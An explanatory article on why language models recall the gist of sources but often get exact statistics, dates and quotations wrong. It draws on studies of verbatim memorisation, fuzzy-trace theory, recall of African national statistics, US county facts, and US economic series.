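# Why Language Models Recall the Gist of Facts and Sources but Lose Exact Figures and Quotations

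## What it means for a language model to remember something

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, and many people now use them to look things up. A model will often describe a law, a survey or a novel correctly but give the wrong date, the wrong percentage, or a quotation that appears nowhere in the source. This fault is easier to understand once one knows how a model produces an answer and where the information in it comes from.

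### Predicting one token at a time

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and 100 tokens of English come to about 75 words. Alibaba's Qwen models give every digit its own token, while Meta's newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a single token for each number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). So one model writes 48173 in five steps and another writes it in two, as 481 and then 73, but neither handles it as one quantity.

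To write an answer, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At the start of training, a model fills the gap more or less at random. After training on a lot of text, it favours likely words such as "right", though "around" and "back" remain possible.

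The software usually picks the next token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token.

Sampling also makes it harder to test what a model can recall, since a single right or wrong answer may be due to chance. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by asking each model every question eight times at temperature 1 and counting a question as passed only if more than half of the gradable answers were correct.

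### Weights, context and training

A language model can draw on information from two places when it answers. One is its weights, also called parameters, the large set of numbers that training adjusts and that stays fixed until the developers train the model again. The other is the context, the text in front of the model while it answers, including the question and any document the user has pasted in. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context to a person's working memory. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) places what a model gained from training in its weights, "with some slight oversimplification", and what it takes from the current input in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing that input.

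The same question can therefore set two different tasks. A user who asks for an unemployment rate without attaching a document is asking the model to answer from memory, meaning from its weights alone. If the user pastes in the statistical bulletin first, the task is to find the number in the text and copy it. Search tools make the first task more like the second through retrieval, which means fetching documents and placing them in the context before the model answers.

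During pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The standard procedure has no separate step for storing facts. It also treats a census figure no differently from a conjunction, because the penalty on each token depends only on how improbable the model had made it. If fifty newspaper articles describe the same study in different ways and only two print its main percentage, all fifty push the weights towards the story but only two push them towards the number.

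After pretraining, a model is good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions, as Anthropic notes in its account of the process. Developers then refine it with fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of answers guide changes to the weights. This later training teaches the model to answer as an assistant would. It also affects when the model abstains, that is, says "I don't know" or declines to answer.

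### Gist recall and exact recall

Gist recall means correctly giving a source's meaning, story or approximate figures without its exact figures or words. Exact recall means giving a figure, date or passage exactly as it appears in the source. Suppose a housing charity publishes a report which finds that 37 per cent of a city's tenants spend more than half their income on rent, and a user asks a model about the report without attaching it. The model correctly says that the charity surveyed tenants across the city, found that rents were taking up too much of their income, and called for more social housing, but it gives the share as 34 per cent.

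A model can recall a figure's rough size and still get the exact figure wrong. Suppose the correct figure is 37, and the model, writing digit by digit, has settled on 3 as the first digit. For the second digit, its weights give 4 a probability of 40 per cent and 7 a probability of 30 per cent, with the other digits sharing the rest. At temperature 1, the model writes 37 about three times in ten, but every answer is in the thirties, so the rough size is always right. At temperature 0, it always writes 34, so getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that the answer is correct.

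Quotations are even harder to recall, because the chance of reproducing a passage word for word is the product of the chances of getting each token right in turn. If every token had a 98 per cent chance, a model would reproduce a 75-word passage of about 100 tokens correctly only about 13 per cent of the time (0.98^100). To reproduce it about 99 per cent of the time, the model would need a 99.99 per cent chance on each token. Recalling the gist doesn't require an exact sequence of tokens, because many sentences have the same meaning and any of them will do.

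When the weights give little guidance about a digit, some evidence suggests that the model's choice depends partly on how common each digit is in ordinary text. In many real collections of numbers, small leading digits are much more frequent than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with digit d as log10(1 + 1/d), which is about 30 per cent for 1 and under 5 per cent for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, confirmed that a large body of training text follows this pattern. They gave six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and inspect) seven kinds of calculation problem, with answers chosen so that each digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often.

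The models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B, the digit 1 often made up more than 12 per cent of the digits written, compared with the 10 per cent expected from an unbiased model. The first wrong digit in its incorrect answers was skewed even more strongly towards small values. Switching off a small group of digit-favouring units inside the models corrected some wrong answers, which is decent evidence that the bias causes errors. It is reasonable to guess that half-remembered statistics drift towards small digits in the same way, but the experiment tested only calculation tasks on fairly small models.

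### Whether a model keeps copies

OpenAI says its models do not retain copies of their training data. It compares ChatGPT to a teacher who, after long study, can explain ideas without reproducing the original materials verbatim, and *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) describes OpenAI's models as "learning machines, not databases". This is a fair description of the usual case, since models very often learn facts without memorising any document that contains them (*FictionalQA*, 2025). *FictionalQA* also gives the standard test for verbatim memorisation, which is to split a training passage in two, show the model the opening, and check whether it produces the rest exactly.

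Language models can recite some passages word for word. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) reports experiments that continued the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open research models, with chosen sequences inserted into the text. A sequence had to recur a non-trivial number of times before the models would recite it, and versions from later in training memorised more readily than earlier ones. Reciting also drew on the model's general command of language, which made it very hard to remove a memorised passage without damaging the model's other abilities. Verbatim recall therefore seems to differ both from looking up a stored text and from having a general understanding of a subject.

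On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the judges held that memorising song lyrics in a model is an act of reproduction under copyright law. The summary in *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* adds that the court was convinced the lyrics were reproducibly contained in ChatGPT versions 4 and 4o, and lists the case as pending before the higher court. OpenAI had acknowledged in its 2024 statement that models occasionally repeat text, and that this happens more with text that appears often in the training data. The two sides disagree about the law and the word "copy", but they are closer on how the model behaves in practice. It contains no file of lyrics, yet the right prompt can still make it produce some of them.

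### The comparison with human memory

Psychologists distinguish between gist and verbatim memory. Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory holds that people form both kinds of memory of the same event. According to Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, gist representations carry meaning and support intuition, while verbatim representations carry surface detail and support precise analysis. Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, call the distinction central to research on false memory, decision-making, child development and ageing.

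The theory covers numbers directly. *Linear Spatial–Numeric Associations Aid Memory for Single Numbers* gives an example similar to the tenants' report: a farmer has 5 sheep, 11 cows and 3 dogs. The verbatim memory holds those three figures for a short time. The gist memory holds something like "more cows than dogs" or "about six", and lasts longer.

Language models' memory resembles human memory only in behaviour, and even there the evidence is mixed. A standard test of gist-driven error in people uses lists of related words. A person who studies "rest, nap, doze, slumber" may later "remember" the word "sleep", which was not on the list. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), the larger language models did not make this mistake, whereas people in the human study used as its baseline wrongly recognised such words 70 per cent of the time. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*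 (2025), however, reports that models are about as prone to these false memories as people are. In at least the first of these tests, the word lists were in the context, so the result bears on how well a model reads its context and hardly at all on what its weights hold.

Human and model memory differ more in mechanism than in behaviour. Fuzzy-trace theory proposes that people store separate verbatim and gist traces, and that the verbatim trace fades sooner. Huang and colleagues found no separate mechanism for verbatim text in language models, and a model's weights do not fade between answers.

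### Why "forget" is a loose word

For the same reason, it is misleading to say that a model has forgotten a figure. Further training can overwrite what earlier training put into the weights, which resembles forgetting, but a missing detail usually has one of three other explanations.

The model may never have learned the exact figure or quotation. The source may be missing from the training text or too recent to be in it. Anthropic, for example, gives June 2026 as the training data cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1. The source may also have appeared too rarely for the model to learn its details, and weights can store only a limited number of facts. Sometimes developers prevent exact learning on purpose. Apertus, an open model, was trained with Goldfish Loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the training signal so that the model never learns a passage as one continuous run. Apertus's developers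 included Project Gutenberg books in the training text up to 128 times, then prompted the model with long openings from them. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the continuations resembled the real text no more than unrelated Gutenberg books did.

A model may instead store a detail but be unable to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues call facts that were never stored empty shelves and facts that can't be retrieved lost keys. They treat a fact as encoded, meaning held in the weights, if the model can complete the original passage around it, even when it can't answer a direct question about the fact.

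The model may also be able to recite the text but have been trained not to. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes a request for the lyrics of a copyrighted song. The approved reply declines to give the full lyrics and offers an analysis of the key themes (OpenAI, 2025). A company can get the same result without training by putting an instruction in the context. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes one in the system prompt of Claude Fable 5.1, the text that Anthropic places ahead of each conversation. The instruction bars Claude from reproducing lyrics, poems and passages from books and articles, in whole or in part, and has it offer to describe or analyse the work instead. Songs and poems first published before 1929 are exempt.

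A model that declines to quote a text but still summarizes it looks the same as one that remembers only the gist, and the refusal doesn't show whether the exact words are in its weights. Such refusals are easy to spot because the model declines openly. They rarely explain a wrong statistic, because the rules behind them protect creative works and private information, and OpenAI's 2024 statement expressly allows models to state facts. A wrong percentage nearly always means that the model never learned the figure or could not retrieve it, and a single wrong answer doesn't show which.

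Someone looking up a fact needs a different remedy in each case. If the figure was never stored in the weights, rewording the question will produce it only by luck, and the reader has to give the model the source. If the figure is stored but the model fails to retrieve it, a reworded question or a few lines of surrounding text may be enough. If the developers have blocked the model from reproducing the passage, the reader has to go to the original. The open questions are when each case occurs, for which kinds of fact, and how someone who sees only a fluent answer could tell them apart.

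## Official statistics for 54 African countries

Official statistics are a good test of exact recall because each has a published value that anyone can check. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) used them to measure what language models recall about Nigeria, and then about all 54 African countries. The researchers wanted to find out why models fail to give Nigerians the correct national figures. A model might handle Yorùbá or Hausa poorly, or it might be unable to recall the figure in any language.

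### The same questions about three countries

Native speakers and statisticians at the university wrote 100 questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin about population and health, then translated them into English. They collected an official answer to each question for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each of the eight models was asked all 100 questions in five languages for three countries, or 1,500 in total. Each prompt contained only the question and an instruction to reply with just the answer.

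One question is "What age range was used for all Nigerian women interviewed in the 2024 NDHS?", which refers to the Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey. All eight models gave the correct answer, 15 to 49 years, in English, but only four did in Yorùbá. This is one of the easier questions, because the same programme usually interviews women of these ages in other countries, so a model could answer correctly without having learned anything about the Nigerian survey.

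Claude Opus 5 marked the answers right or wrong, although it was also one of the eight models tested. Its instructions were to accept numbers that were "the same or very close", such as 89 per cent for 88.9, so a wrong mark should mean the model missed by more than a rounding error. Afolabi and colleagues set no exact margin and left human checks of the marking for later work.

The table gives the percentage of right answers in each language of the question, averaged over the eight models.

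| Country asked about | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| UK | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| US | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

The three strongest models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66 and 79 per cent on the British and American questions but only 28 or 29 per cent on the Nigerian questions in English. No model scored above 31 per cent on Nigeria in any language. The British and American scores show that models can learn many official figures. Two small models fine-tuned for Nigerian languages scored 15 and 11 per cent on Nigeria in English, so the fine-tuning had not supplied the facts.

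The three sets of answers are not fully comparable, even though they share the same questions. For Nigeria, 81 of the 100 answers come from the report of the 2024 survey, so a model that had memorised that report would have done very well. The British and American answers come from a wider range of sources. An AI research assistant found them and the Nigerian question-writers then checked them, which may have favoured figures that are easy to find online. These differences could explain some of the 30-point gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

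### Language and age as explanations

Asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowers the Nigerian score by 9 points and the other two by 22 to 24 points, a loss of between 44 and 47 per cent of the English score in every case. But the models get four out of five Nigerian answers wrong even in English, so language can't be the main problem.

To find out whether models knew the answer but struggled to write it in a Nigerian language, Afolabi and colleagues repeated the Nigerian questions in the four languages and asked for replies in English. The average scores barely changed. The largest gain was 1.9 points, in Yorùbá, and the Hausa score fell by 0.9. The test doesn't establish their conclusion that a model which fails a Nigerian question in Yorùbá does not know the fact, because the question was still in Yorùbá. Four models gave the right age range in English but missed it in Yorùbá, so they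 did know the fact. For questions that models miss even in English, the test can't show whether the figure is missing from the weights or the model just can't retrieve it.

Afolabi and colleagues concluded that the age of the Nigerian facts is not what makes them hard for models. Models answered 9.2 per cent of questions on the 2006 census correctly, against 8.6 per cent for the 2024 survey. The team made this comparison because the 2024 figures might have been too new for the models. The survey's final report came out in 2025, and the two fine-tuned models build on Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024.

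This check is weak because only three of the hundred questions draw on the 2006 census. Eight models answered those three questions in five languages, giving 120 answers, so 9.2 per cent is just 11 answers. Also, at least one of the three isn't about an old statistic, since it asks how many population classifications the census used. Recency could still explain part of the Nigerian result.

### All 54 countries

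Afolabi and colleagues then wrote a larger set of questions, in English only, and put them to Claude Opus 5. The 6,689 questions cover the same mix of subjects for each African country, with 118 to 125 questions per country. Software fetched the statistics directly from the databases of the World Bank and the DHS Program, which runs household health surveys in many countries. Official sources sometimes disagree, on fertility rates for example, so the team took each measure from a single source for all 54 countries.

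Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 95.8 per cent of the 689 questions on culture and 97.7 per cent of the 642 on politics, but 26.0 per cent of the 5,358 statistical questions. It could name capitals, leaders and landmarks across the continent but could not give most of the fertility, mortality and economic figures for the same countries.

The model's overall accuracy ranged from 28.8 per cent for Chad to 58.4 per cent for Morocco. About a fifth of the questions cover culture and politics, and the model got nearly all of those right. If those questions are excluded, it seems to have known about one in ten of the statistics on Chad and about half of those on Morocco.

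This looks like gist recall without exact recall, but the test can't confirm it. Answers were marked only right or wrong, so the results don't show whether the model knew the rough size of the figures it got wrong. The easy questions also ask about famous facts and mostly have names as answers, so either difference could explain why they were easier. The Nigerian set has the same problem. Models got 59.8 per cent on its eleven questions about the statistical system, such as what the initials NPC stand for (National Population Commission), and these are the only questions in the set without numerical answers. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether fame or the type of answer makes the difference there.

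### The same split in American counties

A test of little-known facts that are not numbers would help to separate the two. The closest to this is *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026), which tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on questions about 526 US counties. The numerical questions come from the Census Bureau and other official sources and cover measures such as average household size and the share of cropland that farmers fertilise. A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 2 per cent of the official value.

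For the rest, OpenAI's o3 model wrote questions from discussions on local Reddit forums and from local news articles. One example it was given to imitate was "What fungus linked to bird feces raised public health concern in Honolulu?" These questions have short factual answers that few people outside the county would know. A smaller OpenAI model graded the replies and agreed with human graders on 96 per cent of a sample of 200.

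Models that could search the web achieved the best scores, 56.8 per cent on the non-numerical questions and 15.5 per cent on the numerical ones. Among models answering from memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 52.5 and 12.8 per cent.

Comparing this with the African results roughly separates the effect of obscurity from the effect of numerical answers, although the models and the marking differ. Strong models get nearly all famous facts that are not numbers, such as African capitals and leaders, and most of the national figures for Britain and America. The best score falls to about half on little-known facts that are not numbers, and to about an eighth on little-known numbers. Obscurity and numerical answers each seem to make recall harder, and results are worst when a fact has both. The American models were older, which probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat.

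Web search raised GPT-4.1's score on numerical questions from 6.2 to 15.5 per cent but lowered its score on the other questions from 47.0 to 35.6 per cent. With search, it gave no real answer to about 7 per cent of those other questions, all of which it had answered without search. These missing answers can account for at most 7 of the 11 points it lost, so some of what it found online must have misled it. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the non-numerical questions by 4.3 points and left its score on numbers unchanged. Gao and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, but that figure matches a comparison with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Country statistics are scattered across tables that search engines index poorly, which may be why neither model got far with them.

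### How much people have written about a place

If obscurity matters, recall should rise with the amount of text about a subject. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured this for scholarly references. They asked 38 models to list ten publications on each of 24 topics, checked the lists against library databases, and gave each a quality score from 0 to 1. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the scores roughly followed

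quality = σ(1.48 log10 P + 0.46 log10 S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In the steep middle of the curve, ten times as many works adds about 0.12 to the score, and a model ten times as large adds about 0.37. Towards either end, both gains shrink. The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32.

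Smith and colleagues could not inspect the models' training text, and they didn't test numerical facts. But the curve suggests a weakness in one of Afolabi and colleagues' arguments. They infer that online prominence can't explain the Nigerian gap because models score almost the same on Britain and America, though America has a much larger presence online. On a curve like this one, twice as much text adds only three or four points, so two of the best-documented countries in the world should score about the same. Comparing them tells us little about what happens where documents are scarce.

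Accuracy also varies by region on other kinds of question. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics on about 200 countries. Their answers were off by an average of 32 per cent for North America and 46 per cent for Sub-Saharan Africa. *ListQA* (2026), which uses questions drawn from Wikipedia, found that models from every family did worst on Africa and Asia. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that models estimate the results of national opinion surveys more accurately for countries with higher incomes and more internet users. Income and internet use each accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation between countries.

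Within Africa, however, a country's fame does not predict accuracy well. Claude Opus 5 scored 52.8 per cent on Guinea, 46.8 on South Africa and 36.0 on Nigeria, the continent's most populous country. Each country had around 125 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Guinea's lead over Nigeria is 17 points. Moayeri and colleagues likewise found that neither a country's population nor the size of its economy tracked the errors closely. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) found that, in American data, models did better on urban areas when the questions came from news and worse when they came from social media. Accuracy probably depends on how often people have written down the particular fact, which is only loosely related to how well known the place is.

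Language models can get even much-discussed figures wrong. In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) at the International Monetary Fund tested whether ChatGPT could give the growth rates of the G7 economies from the latest issue of the Fund's *World Economic Outlook*. According to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), ChatGPT's responses were correct 17 per cent of the time when each request was made in a separate conversation. This task is harder than the *NaijaFacts* one because the Fund revises its figures and the request was for one particular edition.

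Even without documents that state a figure, a model can come close by estimating. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) compared the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 with census figures for small areas of Cook County, Illinois, which contains Chicago. The typical error was 15 to 17 per cent for census tracts and 28 to 32 per cent for block groups, the smaller units within them. The answers were usually nearer to the 2020 census count than to a later official estimate, but this doesn't show that the models remembered the count, because a simulated guesser with the same accuracy and no memory of either number showed the same pattern. A model can therefore give a roughly correct figure without partly remembering it, by working out a plausible number from what it knows about that kind of place.

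### Are the figures hidden in tables?

Afolabi and colleagues think the form of the data explains the results for Africa. They argue that every figure in their test is public but sits in a table inside a PDF report, while models train mostly on running prose. This fits the way models learn from repetition, since a capital city appears in thousands of sentences and a district-level vaccination rate may appear once, in a column of other numbers.

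Training text may lose long reports. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive is a major source of training data, cut files off at 1 mebibyte (about a million bytes) until March 2025, when it raised the limit to 5 mebibytes (*Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, 2026). A national survey report can easily exceed the old limit.

The team did not test this idea, and parts of their study fit it badly. The statistics for the 54 countries came from online databases, so those figures are available outside PDF reports. Moayeri and colleagues thought many models had probably already been trained on World Bank data, because models sometimes cited the Bank for figures they got wrong. British and American agencies also publish their statistics in tables. If tables are the obstacle, the models must have learned the British and American numbers elsewhere, most likely from journalists, researchers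 and encyclopedia editors who repeat them in sentences. In that case, Nigerian figures are hard to recall mainly because fewer people restate them, and the PDF format matters less.

Afolabi and colleagues say their explanation favours fetching the tables when a user asks over doing more pretraining, but they also call for adding African statistics to the training text. They plan to test the second remedy in later work by adding statistical tables to a model's training data and seeing whether its score on these questions rises. Some developers already train on similar material. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes adding tens of millions of PDF documents to the training data, using software that recovers the tables, so it should be possible to compare models trained with and without such documents.

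## US economic figures recalled from memory

The African tests marked each answer right or wrong, so they could not show how wrong figures differ from the true ones. With economic series, researchers can plot a model's answers against a long run of published values and see where they differ. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, in a Federal Reserve staff paper titled *Total Recall?*. Newer models have replaced that one, but the paper describes the model's errors in unusual detail.

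### Right about the cycle, wrong about the quarter

The model had no search tool, and its training data ended in April 2024. The economists asked it for four quarterly series from the 1940s onwards: the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation over the past year, growth in real GDP (the economy's total output, adjusted for inflation) and growth in industrial production. Both growth rates are annualised, meaning they show how much growth there would be if the quarter's pace continued for a year. The economists asked for the fully revised value, told the model to reason step by step, and required one number even if it was unsure. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 1 barely changed the GDP estimates.

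The table shows the model's typical error in percentage points. It is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses.

| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The model's unemployment figures were close to the actual ones throughout, as were its inflation figures from about 1990. For GDP, it reproduced recessions and recoveries but missed many of the swings from one quarter to the next. An error of one percentage point is large for GDP because growth in an ordinary quarter is only two or three per cent. For industrial production, the model reproduced almost none of the quarterly movement.

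The better scores for unemployment and inflation may reflect how slowly both series move rather than better memory, since a model that knows the rough level for the year is usually close. The larger errors for early decades are also hard to interpret. There may be less training text about the 1950s, but the economy was also more volatile then, so an equally vague memory would produce larger errors. For most of the series, the typical error roughly doubled over the year before the training data ended, perhaps because people had not yet written much about those months.

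Some answers were estimates rather than recalled figures. The slides that Crane and colleagues presented in June 2025 include a full reply about the last quarter of 1945. The model wrote that the war had ended in August and that economies tend to shrink after a war, gave a range of -2 to -5 per cent, and answered -3.5 per cent, the middle of the range. The official quarterly series for real GDP begins only in 1947, so the model probably had no published figure to recall.

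### First estimates mixed with revisions

The United States publishes its first GDP estimate about a month after a quarter ends, then revises it as fuller data arrive. *Forecasting in the Fog* reports an average of 10.3 revisions per GDP figure in its 2026 comparison of first-released and revised data. News reports mostly carry the first estimate, while later histories carry revised ones, and the training text often doesn't make clear which kind of figure it gives.

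For example, the Bureau of Economic Analysis first reported that real GDP shrank at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis. A month later it put the fall at 6.2 per cent, and in 2011 at 8.9 per cent. Its figure now is about 8.5 per cent. All four figures were official at some point, and all are in print.

To see which version the model recalled, Crane and colleagues calculated what mixture of the first estimate and the fully revised figure best reproduced its answers for 1980 to 2019. When the prompt asked for the revised figure, the best mixture was 59 per cent revised figure and 41 per cent first estimate, whereas a model that recalled the revised figures would put no weight on the first estimates. When the prompt asked for the first estimate, the best mixture was 66 per cent first estimate and 34 per cent revised figure, so the model still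 did not separate the two versions.

Applied to the end of 2008, these weights give:

- asked for the revised figure: 0.59 × (-8.5) + 0.41 × (-3.8) = -6.6 per cent
- asked for the first estimate: 0.66 × (-3.8) + 0.34 × (-8.5) = -5.4 per cent

These are the answers that the average weights imply, and the model's actual replies for that quarter may have differed. Both correctly describe a severe contraction but are about two points from the figure requested. The calculation also requires the weights to add up to 100 per cent. Without that condition, they add up to 86 per cent, with a constant of 0.8 points, and the implied answer for the revised figure is -4.9 per cent. So the model tended to shrink large swings as well as mix the versions.

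The averages don't show whether any single reply contained a blended number. A model that gave the first estimate in four runs and the revised figure in six would produce the same weights as one that blended the two in every run. A user who asks once would get a figure that nobody ever published from the model that blends, but could get a genuine figure of the wrong kind from the other.

### Quarters pulled towards their neighbours

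The model's GDP line is much flatter than the real one, as if each answer were an average over several quarters. To test for this, the economists asked for first estimates again and told the model to use no data from later quarters. They then compared two quantities:

recall error = actual growth in the quarter − the model's answer

surprise = actual growth in the next quarter − the growth that professional forecasters had expected

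Forecasters could not predict the surprise in the next quarter's growth, so a model that followed the instruction should make errors unrelated to it. A simple comparison found no relationship, but one appeared when the economists controlled for the forecast and for growth in the current quarter and the two before it. Each point of unexpected growth in the next quarter raised the model's answer for the current one by 0.16 points between 1990 and 2024, leaving out 2020, and by 0.27 points between 1960 and 1989.

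Crane and colleagues call this preliminary evidence. The relationship disappears when they analyse 1960 to 2024 as one period, although that period includes the large swings of 2020. The evidence also depends on the forecasters having used the available information well. A model that forecast better than the professionals could in principle anticipate some of the surprise, but it is hard to see why it would make predictable errors when recalling the current quarter.

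In the same calculation, with the other factors held fixed, an extra point of actual growth in a quarter raised the model's answer by only about half a point in the later period and a quarter of a point in the earlier one. In the later period, an extra point in the previous quarter raised the answer by 0.15, and growth in the next quarter had almost the same effect. The model therefore tends to recall a weak quarter between two strong ones as ordinary.

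The model may have learned the neighbouring figures and mixed them up, or it may have learned only that the year was a good one and estimated a typical number, much as it did for 1945. The test detects the pull of the neighbouring quarters but doesn't show which process causes it.

### Release dates

Crane and colleagues found that the model's memory of dates was similarly rough. For each day in the 60 weeks from 1 January 2014, they told the model to assume it was 5pm on that day and asked for the latest month whose official figure had been released. They repeated this ten times for each of 13 monthly indicators.

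The model usually recalled roughly when a release was due but could be off by a few days. For example, it was confident in early January 2015 that the December jobs report had already appeared. These reports normally come out on the first Friday of the month, which was 2 January, but this one came out on 9 January. The model seems to have learned the usual schedule but not this exception to it.

For each of the 13 indicators, on fewer than 7 per cent of days, the model named data that did not yet exist in most of its answers. These days differed between indicators, so on 20.2 per cent of days the model made this mistake in most of its answers for at least one indicator. The opposite mistake, naming an old release when a newer one was out, was more common. Telling the model to treat both mistakes as equally bad improved its accuracy on construction spending and worsened it on consumer prices.

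### Why GPT-4o did so much better

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, got a very different result with OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They gave the model the name of a series and a date and asked for the value. For dates from January 1990 to September 2023, its average error was 0.03 percentage points for monthly unemployment, 0.04 for inflation and 0.15 for GDP growth. The unemployment rate is reported in tenths of a point, so if the model also answered in tenths, at least about two-thirds of its unemployment answers must have been exactly right.

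It also gave the closing level of the S&P 500 with an average error of 0.61 per cent over 8,488 trading days, and on some days the level was exact. But its figures showed the index moving in the wrong direction on about one day in five. For dates after the training data ended, the average error was 17 per cent, which is strong evidence that the earlier accuracy came from memory.

Some of the gap between the studies comes from the questions. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested GDP only from 1990 and asked for the earliest estimate. Claude also recalled the earliest estimates better than the revised figures for the 2010s, with typical errors of 0.55 and 1.07 points. At least one of their GDP tests used growth over a full year, which smooths out quarterly swings. A one-point mistake in a single quarter's annualised rate changes the yearly rate by about a quarter of a point. They also reported plain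 average errors, which are never larger than the root mean square error for the same answers.

The prompts differed too. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked for a precise answer and a confidence score, while the Federal Reserve prompt invited the model to reason toward an estimate, which may have encouraged replies like the one about 1945. Crane and colleagues suspected that the model or the prompt explained the difference in results. Neither study tested the other's model, so it is unclear how much the model and the prompt each contributed.

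GPT-4o recalled figures more accurately for well-known companies and recent dates. Lopez-Lira and colleagues sorted American companies into five groups by market value and asked the model for month-end share prices. The average error was 24.7 per cent for the smallest companies and 11.3 per cent for the largest. For about the last ten years before the training cutoff, the errors were 15.2 and 3.2 per cent respectively. Recency made an even greater difference for the monthly change in employment, where the average error was 66 per cent over the whole period but rounded to zero for the last ten years.

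A company's fame did not always improve recall, however. GPT-4o was off by an average of 0.37 per cent on Meta's share price, but by 36 per cent on Apple's and 27 per cent on Microsoft's. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that older prices are diluted in the training text, since Apple and Microsoft have much longer price histories.

Share prices also exist in more than one version, which could explain some of these errors. When a company splits its shares, data providers restate its earlier prices downwards. Apple has split its shares several times, whereas Meta never has. Almost all of GPT-4o's error on Apple came from estimates that were too low, as expected if the model often gave the restated price where the test used the original. Giving the model the two previous month-end prices, which would indicate the version in use, cut the Apple error to 5.9 per cent. Lopez-Lira and colleagues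 did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the same question would have two correct answers, as with GDP.

### Tests on newer models

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a harder test of exact recall in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. They asked models to choose the value published at the time for 2,226 American economic facts from 1999 to 2026. For numerical facts, the four options were about one typical monthly change apart, so knowing the rough level helped little. They also set aside the 47 per cent of numerical questions that a model could get right by choosing the option nearest the previous month's value.

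GPT-5 got 76 per cent right and GPT-4o got 50 per cent, compared with about 27 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o scored far lower than its results in the earlier study would suggest, partly because the questions include individual share prices and months after its training ended. On share prices alone, GPT-5 scored 59 per cent and GPT-4o 33 per cent. These scores probably overstate exact recall, because choosing from a list is easier than producing a figure unaided.

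GPT-5 was also poor at indicating which figures it could get right. When asked for Intel's closing price for January 2021, it chose the option saying that it did not know the value, but still picked the correct answer, 55.51. It was right on 61 per cent of the questions where it chose that option.

*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested whether seven open-weight models could recall if first-estimate GDP growth in a given quarter was above or below 2 per cent. It compared their answers with those of small models trained only on text from before the year in question, which could not have included the outcome. Chance would have been too low a benchmark, because some older models beat it on quarters after their training ended, using only general associations with dates. Six of the seven modern models beat the comparison model, and they could tell strong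 years from weak ones. The test could not establish that they remembered individual quarters within a year, since few years contain quarters both above and below 2 per cent.

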